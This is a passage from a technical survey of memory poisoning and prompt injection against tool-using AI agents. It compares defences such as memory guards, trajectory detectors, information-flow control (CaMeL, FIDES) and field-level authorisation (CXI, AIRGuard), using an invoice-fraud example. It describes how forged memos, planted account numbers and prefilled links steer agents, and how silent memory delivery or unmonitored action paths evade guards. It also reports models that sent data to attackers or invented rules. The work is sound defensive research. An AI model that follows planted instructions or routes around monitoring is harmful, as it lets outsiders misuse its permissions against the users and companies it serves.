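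Huang and colleagues tried adding a reminder to the prompt telling the agent not to save rules from outside sources without the user's confirmation. In the calendar tests on Claude Code, this cut the share of PDFs that planted a rule from 83.3 to 6.7 percent. For plain text, the share only fell from 96.7 to 84.4 percent. A second reminder told the agent to get confirmation before disclosing anything because of a stored rule, but the leak rate on Claude Code stayed at 96.7 percent.

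We can learn little about runtime guards from that last result, because the reminder was only text in the prompt. A guard in the harness could have held the calendar invitation until the user approved it.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Patlan, Sheng and Hebbar at Princeton have also planted fake memories in AI agents that people actually use, as d'Oleire Uquillas describes in *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*. He illustrates the danger with a hypothetical assistant that has a user's credit card for booking a flight and goes on a shopping spree the next day because it misremembers something that someone said on Discord. The route is realistic because strangers can write things in a public chat channel that an agent may later recall.

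The best evidence of real-world use comes from Microsoft (2026), which found companies trying to influence what AI assistants remember and which sources they recommend, for marketing purposes. They used links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, which can include an instruction to change the assistant's memory. Microsoft observed attempts across several assistants and says their effectiveness varies by platform and has changed over time as protections evolved.

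Unlike the planted documents, the text from these links arrives as the user's own message, so the harness would presumably treat it as a user's request, even though a company wrote it and the user may not have read it. A guard that trusted everything in the user's turn would let it through. A biased recommendation is also harder to catch than a fraudulent payment, because it may never lead to a tool call that a guard could hold.

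## Where evidence enters an execution and what a guard can see there

Evidence can enter the accounts agent's work at eight points before it pays an invoice, and a guard can run at any of them or at the payment itself. A guard at the memory store could block a false account number months before anyone uses it, but cannot determine whether a payment will ever depend on that number. A guard at the payment tool receives the account number and the amount, but may have no information about where they came from.

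### The entry points

The last column of the table gives the cost of letting something bad through, followed by the cost of blocking something good.

| Entry point | What a guard there can observe | What it cannot yet know | Cost of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory write | The new record, the session it came from and any record it replaces | Which later task will use it, and alongside which other records | A false account number affects every later session that reads it; or the agent forgets a real change of bank |
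| Memory read by a tool call | The query, the records returned and the current task | Whether the model will act on them | The agent pays the wrong account; or it lacks the right one |
| Memory placed in the context by the harness | In the tool-call log, nothing; inside the harness, the records themselves | From the log, whether memory played any part | The same as for a read by tool call, but with no trace of the read |
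| Document retrieval | The passages found, their sources and their ranking | Whether a better passage exists that the search missed | The agent follows an old payment policy; or it finds no policy |
| Tool result | The call and the output | Whether the system behind the tool holds the true value | A wrong register entry confirms a wrong account; or the agent loses its second source |
| Tool description | The text, and any change since the last version | How the tool will behave when the agent calls it | Hostile text reaches every task that offers the tool; or the agent loses the tool |
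| Summary of a long session | The summary, and the original if the harness kept it | Which omitted detail will matter later | A condition on an approval disappears; or the session runs out of room |
| Message from another agent | The sender and the text | What the sender had read | One agent's error becomes another's evidence; or joint work stalls |
| Final action | The tool's name and every parameter | Where each value came from, unless the harness recorded it | The money goes to the wrong account; or the supplier gets paid late |

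*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts defences against memory poisoning by whether they act when a memory is written, when it is read, or just before it affects a decision. Blocking a harmful record when it is written prevents it from doing harm later. Checking records at this stage can also take little computation. *MEMSAD* (2026) presents a filter that looks for statistically unusual records and takes about 2 milliseconds per new record. By contrast, a defence that compares records with one another after each search has to repeat its work for every query.

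A guard that checks memory writes has little information for spotting planted records. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* reports that agents store the subtler kind because it looks like a valid fact, policy or past experience. The paper recommends saving each record's origin with it at the time of writing, so that later searches can rank records from doubtful sources lower.

*MemPoison* adds that some records become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together, or when a particular trigger appears. For example, one note might say that the supplier has changed banks, and another, saved a week later, might contain only an account number. Neither looks alarming alone. In the study's tests, checks made when records were written dealt mainly with those that were harmful by themselves, and no single family of defences covered all three of writing, retrieval and response.

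A guard that runs when the agent reads from memory can compare each record with the current task. *When Agents Remember Too Much* describes a screen in which a language model judges each retrieved memory against the current query and looks for embedded instructions and unverifiable claims. The screen keeps a memory containing an instruction only if its source is trusted. This would probably remove an emailed rule about where to send payments. A bare account number is harder to screen, since the agent may need it for a legitimate reason.

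Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because the harness puts them in the prompt before the user asks for anything. A description can therefore influence a payment even if the agent never calls the tool it describes. Summaries enter the prompt later and replace the text they summarize. If a summary keeps "the manager approved the payment" but drops "for invoice 1038 only", a guard can find the error only if the harness has kept the full session.

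### Six defences against one attack

*Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers* (Leong, 2026) compared six defences against the same four-session attack. Each defence acted on the user's request, retrieved documents, the standing instructions or the agent's tools. In the first session, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules and save any it found. One of the retrieved documents was a forged memo that cited financial regulations and required the agent to copy all outgoing email to an outside auditor, at an address that belonged to the attacker. Two ordinary sessions followed. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project status email. The harness cleared the conversation between sessions, so the rule could persist only in the agent's memory.

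Leong ran the attack 40 times with each defence on each of nine open-weight models. In all 2,520 attack runs, the agent saved something to memory in the first session, which the study counted as a successful injection. The table shows how often the attacker then received the email or its contents. (RAG, in two of the names, stands for retrieval-augmented generation.)

| Defence | Where it acted | Attack success | What happened |
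|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.6% | |
| Minimizer | The user's request | 88.9% | It checked the request for irrelevant text and changed nothing; the rule was in a document |
| Sanitizer | The user's request | 88.9% | It searched the request for signs of injection and found none |
| RAG Sanitizer | Retrieved documents | 88.9% | Its classifier examined the memo in all 360 runs and never removed it |
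| RAG LLM Judge | Retrieved documents | 88.9% | A very small language model called nothing malicious and gave no reasons |
| Prompt Hardening | Standing instructions | 77.8% | Seven of the nine models treated the rule as a legal duty that overrode the security instructions |
| Memory Sandbox | The tools available in the last session | 11.1% | The agent could list the names of its memories but not read their contents |

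The Minimizer and the Sanitizer acted at the wrong point in the execution, so improving them would not have helped. The two retrieval defences acted at a good point but were weak, because the classifier was trained on only 60 examples and the judge had only 1.5 billion parameters. A stronger model might well have flagged a memo that directs all company email to an outsider, so these results are poor evidence against checking documents at retrieval. None of the six defences acted at the memory write, although every attack passed through that step.

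Memory Sandbox stopped the attack completely on eight models by removing the tool that reads a stored value. On the ninth, QwQ-32B, it raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 100% because the agent turned to another entry point. Without any defence, this model put the attacker's address in a draft but declined to send it. With the tool removed, it found the memo again by searching the documents and sent the email in all 40 runs. Leong attributes this to the model treating its own memory as advice but a company document as an order.

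Two other models could not read the stored rule, so each invented one. These rules happened to send the email to harmless addresses. An accounts agent that could not read a supplier's account number might also invent one, with worse results.

Leong reports that Memory Sandbox had no downside when there was no attack, since the agent still completed every task. But the agent could evidently finish the task without reading any stored value. The accounts agent keeps the supplier's bank details in memory so that it can read them later, and removing the tool would prevent that.

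The nine models were chosen for the comparison because the attack had worked on them in an earlier screening. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not save the rule in any of 100 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 saved a warning about the memo instead, and later refused to act on it. The success rates therefore apply to vulnerable models, though the reasons for failure probably apply more widely.

### Memory that arrives without a tool call

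In the same attack, the attacker's address was in memory, and the agent could get it only by calling the memory tool, so a successful attack had to leave a memory read followed by an email in the log of tool calls. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, tested a simple guard that flags any session with this sequence. The guard needs only the names and order of the calls, so a company could apply it without opening the memory store or reading anyone's email.

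On the 2,520 attack runs from the comparison of defences, the rule flagged 1,879 of 1,919 successful attacks and 40 of 601 unsuccessful ones. A classifier using 19 features of the log did slightly better. The test included no ordinary work, because the attacker had planted something in the 601 unsuccessful runs too. The first version of the paper still concluded that blocking attacks in real time looked feasible.

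The revised version is much more cautious, and its most useful idea is retrieval observability. A read is observable if it produces a logged tool call. Many harnesses instead search the memory store themselves and place the results in the prompt, as Claude Code does with the notes it loads at the start of a conversation. The model then already has the attacker's address and can send the email without first calling a tool to read memory. A guard that watches tool calls sees only the call to the email tool and no sign that memory was involved.

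Leong makes this precise with a graph in which each storage operation, read, processing step and action is a node, and an edge joins two nodes when the second uses the first one's output. A log is certain to contain a read before the action only if every path from the planted record to the action passes through at least one logged read, meaning that the logged reads form a cut between the record and the action. If any path has no logged read, an attacker who can choose the path will use it.

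Even a complete log shows only the nodes and their order, not the edges between them. Suppose the accounts agent reads a note about the supplier's delivery days and then pays an account number that the harness had placed in the prompt. The log would be identical if the agent had instead read the account number from memory. To tell the two cases apart, a guard has to inspect what the read returned and what went into the payment.

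Leong counted 289 successful attacks in which the agent could reach the planted record only through a logged call, and the expected sequence appeared in all of them. The attacks covered four models, two ways of querying memory, and both email and document sharing. However, they came from only 87 distinct scenarios, and no single experiment was large enough to show, by its own standard, that exceptions are rarer than one in ten.

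Leong also compared the two kinds of delivery on GPT-4.1. When the agent fetched the rule with a tool call, the classifier flagged all 39 successful attacks. When a search component placed the rule in the prompt, the classifier flagged none of the 57 successful attacks, largely because that version of the agent had no memory tool and so no read to log. The attack worked in 57 of 60 sessions with silent delivery and 39 of 60 with the tool, so an attacker can avoid a logged read without lowering the success rate.

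The log sometimes records the original write to memory even when it doesn't record the later read. In 24 of 28 successful attacks with no logged read, the agent had saved a memory before sending the email, but it had also done so in 22 of 33 harmless sessions. When neither the write nor the read was a tool call, rules based on memory operations caught none of 53 attacks. Other features of the log may still look unusual. In a test modelled on MINJA, the attack in which an ordinary user plants bad examples, the classifier flagged silent attacks because of the general pattern of their steps.

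The detector also raises false alarms. Leong had 13 models recall harmless facts, such as a meeting time, and email their team. Across 4,160 sessions, the detector flagged 24.7 percent of those where reading memory was optional and 57.6 percent of those where it was compulsory. It flagged every session in which a memory read came before an email, and no others. Models that checked their memory before acting, which is usually a good habit, were flagged most often.

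False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 sessions are attacks, a detector that catches 98 percent of them raises 98 correct alarms. At the lower false-alarm rate, it also flags about 2,445 of the 9,900 harmless sessions, so fewer than 4 percent of its alarms are real. That is too few for a guard that blocks email automatically.

An earlier version of the paper suggested also checking whether the recipient was outside the company. Leong tested the combined rule on 129 legitimate emails to clients, vendors and auditors. It flagged 58, and the revised paper withdraws the suggestion.

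The paper also withdraws a claim in earlier drafts that matters for reading such logs, that agents stop consulting memory when the information is already in the prompt. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent retrieved the attacker's address from memory in all 108 trials where both memory and the prompt contained it, and in none of the 108 where only the prompt did. Retrieval depended on whether the memory store held the rule. The requests told the agent to check its memory, so it might behave differently without that instruction.

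A guard that watches only the agent's tool calls can't see the silent search. The harness carries out that search, so it can log each record it adds or pass the record to a guard first. A developer can also make all memory searches go through a logged call. This wouldn't remove the false alarms, but Leong notes that it would reveal where the evidence came from without any change to the detector.

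A guard that reads every silently placed record still cannot predict whether the model will act on it. In the MINJA-style test on GPT-4.1, the search returned the planted example in every trial, usually as the top result. The attack succeeded in 60 of 60 trials on the meeting follow-up task, 18 of 60 on the budget task, and 0 of 60 on the compliance report task.

### Guards at the store, at retrieval and between agents

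Agent Memory Guard, an open-source project of the software security non-profit OWASP, screens every read and write between an agent and its memory store. It can therefore cover silent delivery as long as the harness accesses the store through it. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, it looks for phrases typical of injection, leaked secrets, changes to protected entries and records of unusual size. It also stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, for each entry that should never change, so any alteration produces a mismatch. For each finding, a policy file determines whether the guard allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks the record. Operators can restore an earlier copy of the memory if something gets through.

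In the project's own test, the guard caught 37 of 40 attacks and flagged none of 15 harmless samples, with a median delay of 59 microseconds. Two of the misses were access tokens that exceeded the patterns' maximum length by one and three characters. The third was a record of 58,913 bytes, just under the size limit. With only 15 harmless samples, a guard that wrongly flagged one record in ten would still flag none of them about one time in five.

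The test is also weak evidence of how the guard handles false facts. If the company marks the supplier's account number as a protected entry, the guard should catch any attempt to change it, including a genuine change of bank. If the number is in an ordinary note, none of the listed checks seems likely to flag it. Project leader Vaishnavi Gudur calls the present rules "a first layer". The code is public, so an attacker can read them.

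A guard can also examine how records relate to each other. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) checks the batch of records that a search returns before the model reads them. Its first check ignores content and looks for records that share a writer, arrived in a burst or came from similar contexts, which are signs that someone planted them together. Clean batches pass, and a language model judges borderline ones.

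Deshmukh and Das tested this against 12 attacks in 48 combinations of model, search method and dataset. The full system raised the median share of attacks caught from 30 to 100 percent, with 67.8 percent fewer calls to the judge. Judging records one at a time worked badly even with a large model, Llama 3.1 70B, which caught 31 percent. The much smaller Mistral 7B caught none.

The reported upper bound on false alarms is α + 1/(*N* + 1), or about 8.2 percent. In this type of calibration, α is the error rate the designer accepts and *N* is the number of clean examples used to set the threshold. The bound holds on average and assumes that future clean batches resemble those examples.

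MemShield would suit the case in the previous section where a fact, an incident report and a policy all pointed to the same risky tool, if the store recorded who wrote them and when. A patient attacker could avoid detection by using different accounts and waiting between writes. A single false note about a supplier's bank would have no related entries to reveal it.

*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) places checks between the components of a system in which one model plans, worker models carry out parts of the task, and a final model combines their answers. Six gates check the user's request, the planner's instructions, tool results, memories as a model reads them, each worker's output, and the combined answers. No gate checks outgoing tool calls, so ChannelGuard is a guard on evidence rather than on actions.

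Each gate represents every sentence as a list of numbers and compares it with 20 known attack phrases. The text's risk score is the highest cosine similarity between any sentence and any phrase, where a value near 1 means the two are very close in meaning. At 0.60 or above, the gate blocks the text. Between 0.42 and 0.60 it passes only the first two sentences, and below 0.42 it passes the whole text. Scoring sentences separately prevents an attacker from hiding one bad sentence in a long harmless passage. Trimming the text to two sentences seems less reliable, since a suspicious instruction could be in those two.

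The gate for tool results blocked all 30 attacks on each of five models, but there was little to prevent, since without the gates the same attacks succeeded only twice on the small Qwen model and never on the other four. The gates made a clearer difference to attacks in the user's request, cutting the success rate from 80 to 3 percent on Qwen and from 77 to 10 percent on Llama. They hardly helped when the researchers reworded the attacks, which still succeeded 60 percent of the time on Qwen, 57 percent on Llama and 67 percent on GPT-5.

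Hossain and colleagues also recorded what stopped each attack. On GPT-5 without their gates, no tool or memory attack succeeded, but a filter run by the cloud provider, Microsoft's Azure, had stopped 54 of the 90. They call this "borrowed safety", because a company that changes provider may lose it without noticing. When testing a guard, its developer could easily credit it with stopping attacks that the model or provider would have stopped anyway.

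*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses gates that act when an agent writes a record, when an agent retrieves it, when it moves from private to shared memory, and when another agent reuses it. A false record can pass between agents through shared memory, where a guard that reads only messages would miss it.

The risk score is a weighted sum of eight signals. The two that concern a record's source and history make up 44 percent of the weight, so a record from a doubtful source can score fairly high even if its wording is harmless. The other signals include instructions, claims that the record has been validated, and low trust in the agent that wrote it. When an agent writes a record, the guard can allow, rewrite, quarantine or reject it. Rewriting adds a notice that the content is unverified and lowers the record's trust score, but leaves the original instruction in place. The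 risk limit is 0.48 for retrieval and a stricter 0.34 for sharing. The last gate checks only that a record is active and that the second agent may read it.

Xiong and colleagues tested whether the extra gates were worth having by comparing the full system with a version that filtered only at retrieval, using the same risk score. In a test based on choosing actions in simulated apps, the extra gates raised the share of successful defences from 65.0 to 88.4 percent. Their measure of damage from retrieved records fell from 21.6 to 0.1 percent. This is good evidence for checking at several points, but after each task the system compared its answer with the benchmark's correct one and raised or lowered its trust in the memories it had used. A company would not have those correct answers. An accounts department, for example, might learn that a payment was wrong only when the supplier complained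 weeks later.

### Actions that go around the guard

A guard at the final action has the best view of what the agent is about to do, if the action passes through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent can act on the outside world, including calling a remote tool server, starting another program, opening a network connection directly, scheduling a job for later and handing work to a second agent. It also identifies which paths a control would check in each of several common positions. The table shows four of these positions and leaves out paths where the answer depends on the configuration.

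| Where the control sits | Paths checked | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway in front of remote tool servers | 1 | The full request, including its parameters |
| The same gateway, also carrying calls to local tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3, and 1 more blocked | The full request, including its parameters |
| Permission checks in the harness | 5 | Tool name, parameters and session context |
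| The kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

Actions can bypass every control outside the kernel in five ways. A tool running inside the harness can write a file directly, and a program can contact another service on the same machine. The agent can submit a job to a scheduler or leave a program running after the tool call has ended. A tool server can also send a request back to the harness. Adding a gateway to the harness's own checks doesn't close any of these gaps, but it gives the company more information about the calls that both check.

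Toyoda and colleagues tested part of this analysis with real products. They replayed 15 fixed actions through an agent harness called Pi, without a language model, and used a separate sensor in the kernel to record what happened. Together, Pi's permission checks and a gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit examined all seven tool calls. The other eight actions took effect without any check. They included writing files, starting programs, reading credentials and opening network connections.

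By contrast, ActPlane, a control that works in the kernel, missed all seven tool calls but checked seven of the other eight actions and stopped one of them. The eighth, a network message, went unchecked. A control in the kernel could in principle observe far more, but it checks only the events its developers have connected it to. Based on these figures, running both controls would have left one action unchecked, though the study did not test that combination.

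The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the analysis rests on reasoning about the designs. "Checked" means only that an action crossed a point where the control could examine it, and the control may still make the wrong decision. If the accounts agent paid invoice 1042 through the payment tool, a gateway could read the account number and the amount. If the agent ran a script that contacted the bank directly, the gateway would miss the payment, and a kernel control would normally record the connection to the bank but not the account that received the money.

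## Why evidence may inform an action but not authorise it

A guard that sees every payment still needs a rule for which ones to allow. Several recent designs share the rule that text other people can write may shape what the agent proposes but cannot authorise it. Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AIRGuard*, call violating this rule "authority confusion". In one of their examples, an attacker's document describes an outside web address as an "audit" endpoint. The agent may take note of the description, but the description does not authorise it to send company reports there.

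### The argument

The rule follows from four premises:

1. Only the user or the company's policy can grant the right to make a payment or to set its details.
2. People without that right can write some of what the agent reads.
3. The model cannot reliably tell instructions from information, so any of this text can shape the call it proposes.
4. The harness runs the call with the agent's own permissions, whoever's text shaped it.

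If the harness runs a call simply because the model proposed it, anyone who can write something the agent reads can use the agent's permissions. To prevent this, a guard has to look for authority somewhere those writers cannot modify. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents a harness for coding agents that does this by treating each tool call as an untrusted request and checking it against permissions stored outside the conversation.

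The third premise is the most likely to weaken as models improve. In Leong's tests, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never saved the forged compliance rule, though resisting one attack is weak evidence that a model will resist the next one.

Evidence can inform an action by supplying part of it. In an example from *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a user asks an agent to send money to Alice but does not give her account number. The agent has to look the number up, so the banking tool's reply must influence the transfer. But the reply does not authorise a change of recipient, and the agent should not pay Mallory just because the reply mentions her.

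The same paper examined guards that score how strongly outside content drove an action. On average, taking a necessary value from a legitimate tool instead of the user changed the score more than making the action unauthorised did. A guard that blocked every high-scoring action could therefore stop many ordinary payments.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies the rule to the system's own records too. A log can show that someone approved an earlier action, but it cannot serve as permission for a new one. The design also requires several conditions to hold at once, including a permission for the resource, a limit set for the task, and approval by policy or a person, so human approval cannot make up for a missing permission.

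### The confused deputy

Norman Hardy described the underlying problem in 1988 with an example that *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells. A compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a system directory, which also held a file called BILL. A user who had no right to change BILL told the compiler to write debugging output to it, and the compiler overwrote the file using its own permission.

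Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. *Proof-of-Continuity* gives four conditions: the user lacks a right, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the right because of it. A fraudster's email to the accounts agent can meet all four. The fraudster cannot pay from the company's account, but the agent can, and the email leads it to do so.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case involving several agents. A user asks one agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which contains a stranger's email requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment service accepts the call. The service can verify who is calling but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

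*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for cases where the agent's own user lacks permission for the action. For example, an employee might ask for everyone's salary, and the agent might fetch the figures using its administrator access. Restricting the agent to its user's permissions would prevent this, but it would not stop the invoice fraud, because the clerk is allowed to pay suppliers.

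Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies one object and carries the right to use it. If the compiler had needed such a token from the user before writing the output, it could not have overwritten BILL, because the user had no token for that file.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two designs from 2025 apply the rule by tracking where information flows. *Defeating prompt injections by design*, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, presents one of them, CaMeL. CaMeL's planner writes code, and the plan cannot depend on what the tools return (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*). For invoice 1042, the plan might be to open the email, extract the amount, look up the supplier and pay. The email could fill in the amount but could not add a step.

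*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the model plan as it goes but labels everything it reads as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from both is untrusted, so once the model has read an untrusted email, all its later output is untrusted too. The harness then refuses any consequential action that the policy reserves for trusted contexts.

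If FIDES only labelled results as trusted or untrusted, the agent could do little after opening its first email. FIDES therefore also stores untrusted results in variables. The planning model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. A policy can require a trusted recipient for a message but allow an untrusted body.

If the planner needs to know something about untrusted content, it can ask a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The harness can restrict the answer to a type, such as yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. A yes or no carries only one bit, so an attacker cannot use it to pass on a new instruction. But an attacker who can change the answer can still do damage if the question is whether someone has approved a payment.

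Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. A plain agent running on GPT-4o allowed 152 successful attacks. With the policies enforced, none succeeded, excluding cases the researchers thought the benchmark had misjudged. They had labelled every type of field that the benchmark's attacks used as untrusted, so this result is close to what the design guarantees. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

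| Tasks | Plain agent, no policies | Plain agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovered some of the work that the policies had blocked, except in travel. Many travel tools could run after the agent had read untrusted text, so the policies did not reduce the number of travel tasks the plain agent completed. GPT-4o also did not use the variables well. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks.

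### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

In many tasks, outside text has to determine what the agent does next. Costa and colleagues classified 43.8 percent of the banking tasks this way. Several of these tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocked them as intended, but a user who wanted a bill paid would see this as a failure.

Typed answers are one way to address this, although Costa and colleagues left them out of the AgentDojo test because most of its tasks did not need them. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) offers another, which distinguishes filling in an authorised action from extending it. If a user asks the agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, a search result may supply the file's identifier. If the result also contains an instruction to send a copy to an outside address, following it would extend the action by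 adding a recipient.

The paper's guard, SARA, lets the agent read everything. A separate model records any actions that a tool result suggests, and SARA keeps these records for the rest of the task. A later call with side effects can run only if the user's request or the results of earlier authorised calls support its goal, its place in the sequence of steps and its parameters. The repetition of an attacker's address in a later result does not authorise the agent to use it.

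SARA kept the attack success rate at or below 0.63 percent in four main tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks depend more on what the agent finds. SARA relies on semantic judgments that can be wrong. It also does not cover cases where a user tells the agent to carry out whatever instructions a document contains. The user has then let the document's author decide what the agent does, so a guard has little left to enforce.

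Kolluri and colleagues let the user decide whether to trust the text. If a harmless email lists ten tasks that each require a consequential action, their agent, Prudentia, can ask the user to endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1 percent of AgentDojo tasks without human involvement, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES and 24.3 percent for a plain agent that had to ask before every consequential action.

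They argue that this last figure is the fair comparison, because real products often ask for approval before such actions. That is a good reply for a company that would otherwise check every payment by hand, but a weaker one for a company that would have let the agent work alone.

Endorsing an email also makes everything in it trusted, including an eleventh item in white type. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would catch injected actions, but acknowledge that people who see too many prompts start approving them without much thought. *Secure-CUA* (2026), a design for agents that operate a computer's screen, uses a narrower endorsement that specifies which information the agent may take from untrusted content and how it may use that information.

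### Context-to-Execution Integrity

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies a similar limit to each field of a tool call. Its system, CXI, intervenes later than CaMeL. It lets the model propose a call, then checks whether every important part of the call is authorised.

| Term | Meaning | In the accounts case |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted state | The user's request, the policy, recorded approvals and other trusted sources | The clerk's request |
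| Writable context | Anything an attacker can write or influence | The invoice, other emails and the memory note |
| Typed release | A checked value that may pass from writable context into one named field | The amount on the invoice |
| Opaque data | Copied text that carries no authority | A description of the goods in the payment's comment |
| Protected field | A field that selects, authorises or sets the details of an effect | The account, the amount and the approval |

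The central rule is that writable context may reach a protected field only through an authorised typed release for that particular field. For example, a release can let a file path from an error log fill the field for the file to edit, but the same release cannot choose the tool or mark a change as approved. A similar rule covers the decision to make the call, so a log cannot trigger a second attempt by itself.

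A model may suggest a value for release, but only trusted code can issue the release, after converting the value to a standard form and checking it. The rule covers text that influences the model's choices as well as text the model copies. For example, the name of the payment tool comes from a trusted list, but if an email led the model to choose that tool, CXI treats the choice as writable context. Summaries and memories derived from writable context keep that status, so labels must survive rewriting.

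The harness cannot look inside a model to see what influenced it, so CXI restricts what the model can use when it fills in a protected field. If the company runs the model itself, the reference method is to generate each field separately, from a prompt containing only trusted state and releases valid for that field. If the company calls the model over the internet, one step reads the writable text and extracts typed facts, and a separate step fills in the fields without access to that text.

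A call then passes through six steps:

1. The guard puts the proposed call into a standard form, called the action manifest. For invoice 1042, this would include the account, the amount, the approval and the version of the company's records used for checking.
2. It checks each protected field. Everything that influenced the field must be trusted or released for it, and at least one source must authorise the actual value.
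3. It checks the effect of any content that the tool will interpret, such as a code patch or a database command. The authorisation covers the exact change the patch would make to a particular version of the code. A single payment has no such content, but a file of batch payments might.
4. It checks that the call may happen now, using a capability tied to the manifest.
5. It spends the capability and receives a lease, which is permission to execute this one action.
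6. It runs the call through the guarded route.

If anything changes the account number after the check, the manifest no longer matches and the call fails. If the guard cannot determine what influenced a protected field, it rejects the call.

### Invoice 1042, field by field

A policy for the accounts agent might treat the payment call as follows.

| Field | Where the value may come from | What other text cannot do |
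|---|---|---|
| Operation | The clerk's request to pay invoice 1042 | An email cannot start a payment |
| Supplier | The invoice, through a release that accepts only suppliers in the register | An invoice cannot add a new supplier |
| Account | The register's entry for that supplier | An email, the invoice or the memory note cannot supply another account |
| Amount | The invoice, through a release that accepts only the sum the clerk gave | An invoice altered to 84,200 euros fails the check |
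| Approval | A reference from the company's approval system for this payment | The word "approved" in an email has no effect |
| Comment | The invoice, as opaque data | The copied text cannot fill any protected field |
| Number of payments | A capability that the guard can spend once | An email claiming that the transfer failed cannot cause a second one |

The agent can still use the memory note to notice that the supplier's account has changed, but the account number in the call has to come from the register, so the note no longer determines where the money goes. CXI treats tool outputs as writable by default, so the register is trusted only because the policy marks it as trusted.

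A payment policy that the agent retrieves from company documents can't authorise a payment if other people can edit those documents. The approval limit therefore has to be in the guard's own policy. Even if the agent retrieved an outdated policy, the guard would apply the current limit and hold any payment that exceeded it.

A permitted field, such as the amount, can still carry a false value. If the clerk had not mentioned a sum, the release might check only for a plausible number of euros, and an invoice inflated by 1,000 euros would pass. Costa and colleagues describe a related weakness in FIDES. An email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent would then send to the right person.

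Santos-Grueiro replies that CXI establishes who may set a field, while the code that checks releases decides which values are acceptable. This division is reasonable, but the company still needs a separate check against another source to know whether the amount is right. In an audit, all 40 tasks passed CXI's checks, but 11 still needed review for ordinary problems such as missing tests or out-of-date information.

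### What the uncompleted episodes cost

Santos-Grueiro's experiments show why a guard should not rely on the model to respect the rule. In one adversarial test, models chose an unauthorised value in 196 of 300 trials. A prompt explaining the policy reduced this to 67. Across 192 cases, the rate of unauthorised execution was 100 percent when the only check was that a call had the right form, and zero with CXI, which still admitted the legitimate calls.

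The larger tests included 720 AgentDojo episodes, of which 199 ended in safe completion. These episodes covered six defence conditions, so the figures do not give a completion rate for CXI. The guard issued 204 leases, and Santos-Grueiro observed no escapes, meaning cases where a field, effect or call went through without the required authority. A correctly built guard should allow none, so this result mainly tests whether the software enforces the policy and does not show that the policy is right.

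The results for coding tasks are easier to interpret. In 400 episodes, agents worked on code repositories with the full set of checks:

- 231 episodes ended in safe completion.
- In 73, the software could not parse the model's output.
- In 61, the output was readable but the proposed change had no authorisation for its effect.
- In 35, the authorised change ran but did not complete the task.

There were again no observed escapes. But 42 percent of the episodes did not finish the task, and in a third of them nothing ran at all. Someone would have to retry that work or do it by hand. The 35 changes that ran without success could do more harm. A developer can often undo a bad patch, but an accounts department may not be able to recover a payment.

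The guard may not have caused all 169 unfinished episodes. Some of the 61 refusals may have been correct, and a model can produce unreadable output without any guard. Santos-Grueiro gives no completion rate for the same 400 episodes without CXI, so the guard's effect on the completion rate is unknown.

### Writing the policies

Someone also has to classify every field of every tool. The policies Santos-Grueiro evaluated covered 24 tools and similar endpoints with 149 fields, 85 of them protected, and came with 141 tests for the code that checks values. An initial audit found 18 problems, nine of them serious. They included approvals written in ordinary language, releases without a named destination, and unprotected content that could change a system's behaviour.

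The reply is that the work of classifying fields exists anyway and CXI makes it visible. An unclassified field causes a refusal, so that kind of omission is safe, but a wrongly classified field can let an attack through. *Agenra* has the same limitation, since its guard cannot enforce a requirement that the policy's author left out. Classifying fields is probably worthwhile for a payment tool that a company uses every day, but harder to justify for an agent that connects to dozens of new tools a month.

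### AIRGuard

AIRGuard, by Qin and colleagues, applies the same rule with less detailed policies. It translates each call into a general capability, such as reading or sending, with a target, an expected effect and the source that most directly prompted it. It then compares the call with an authority record, which lists who granted the permission, to whom, for which capabilities and targets, and for how long. A web page or tool output cannot grant permission. Each step of a task may narrow the permission for the whole task but cannot widen it.

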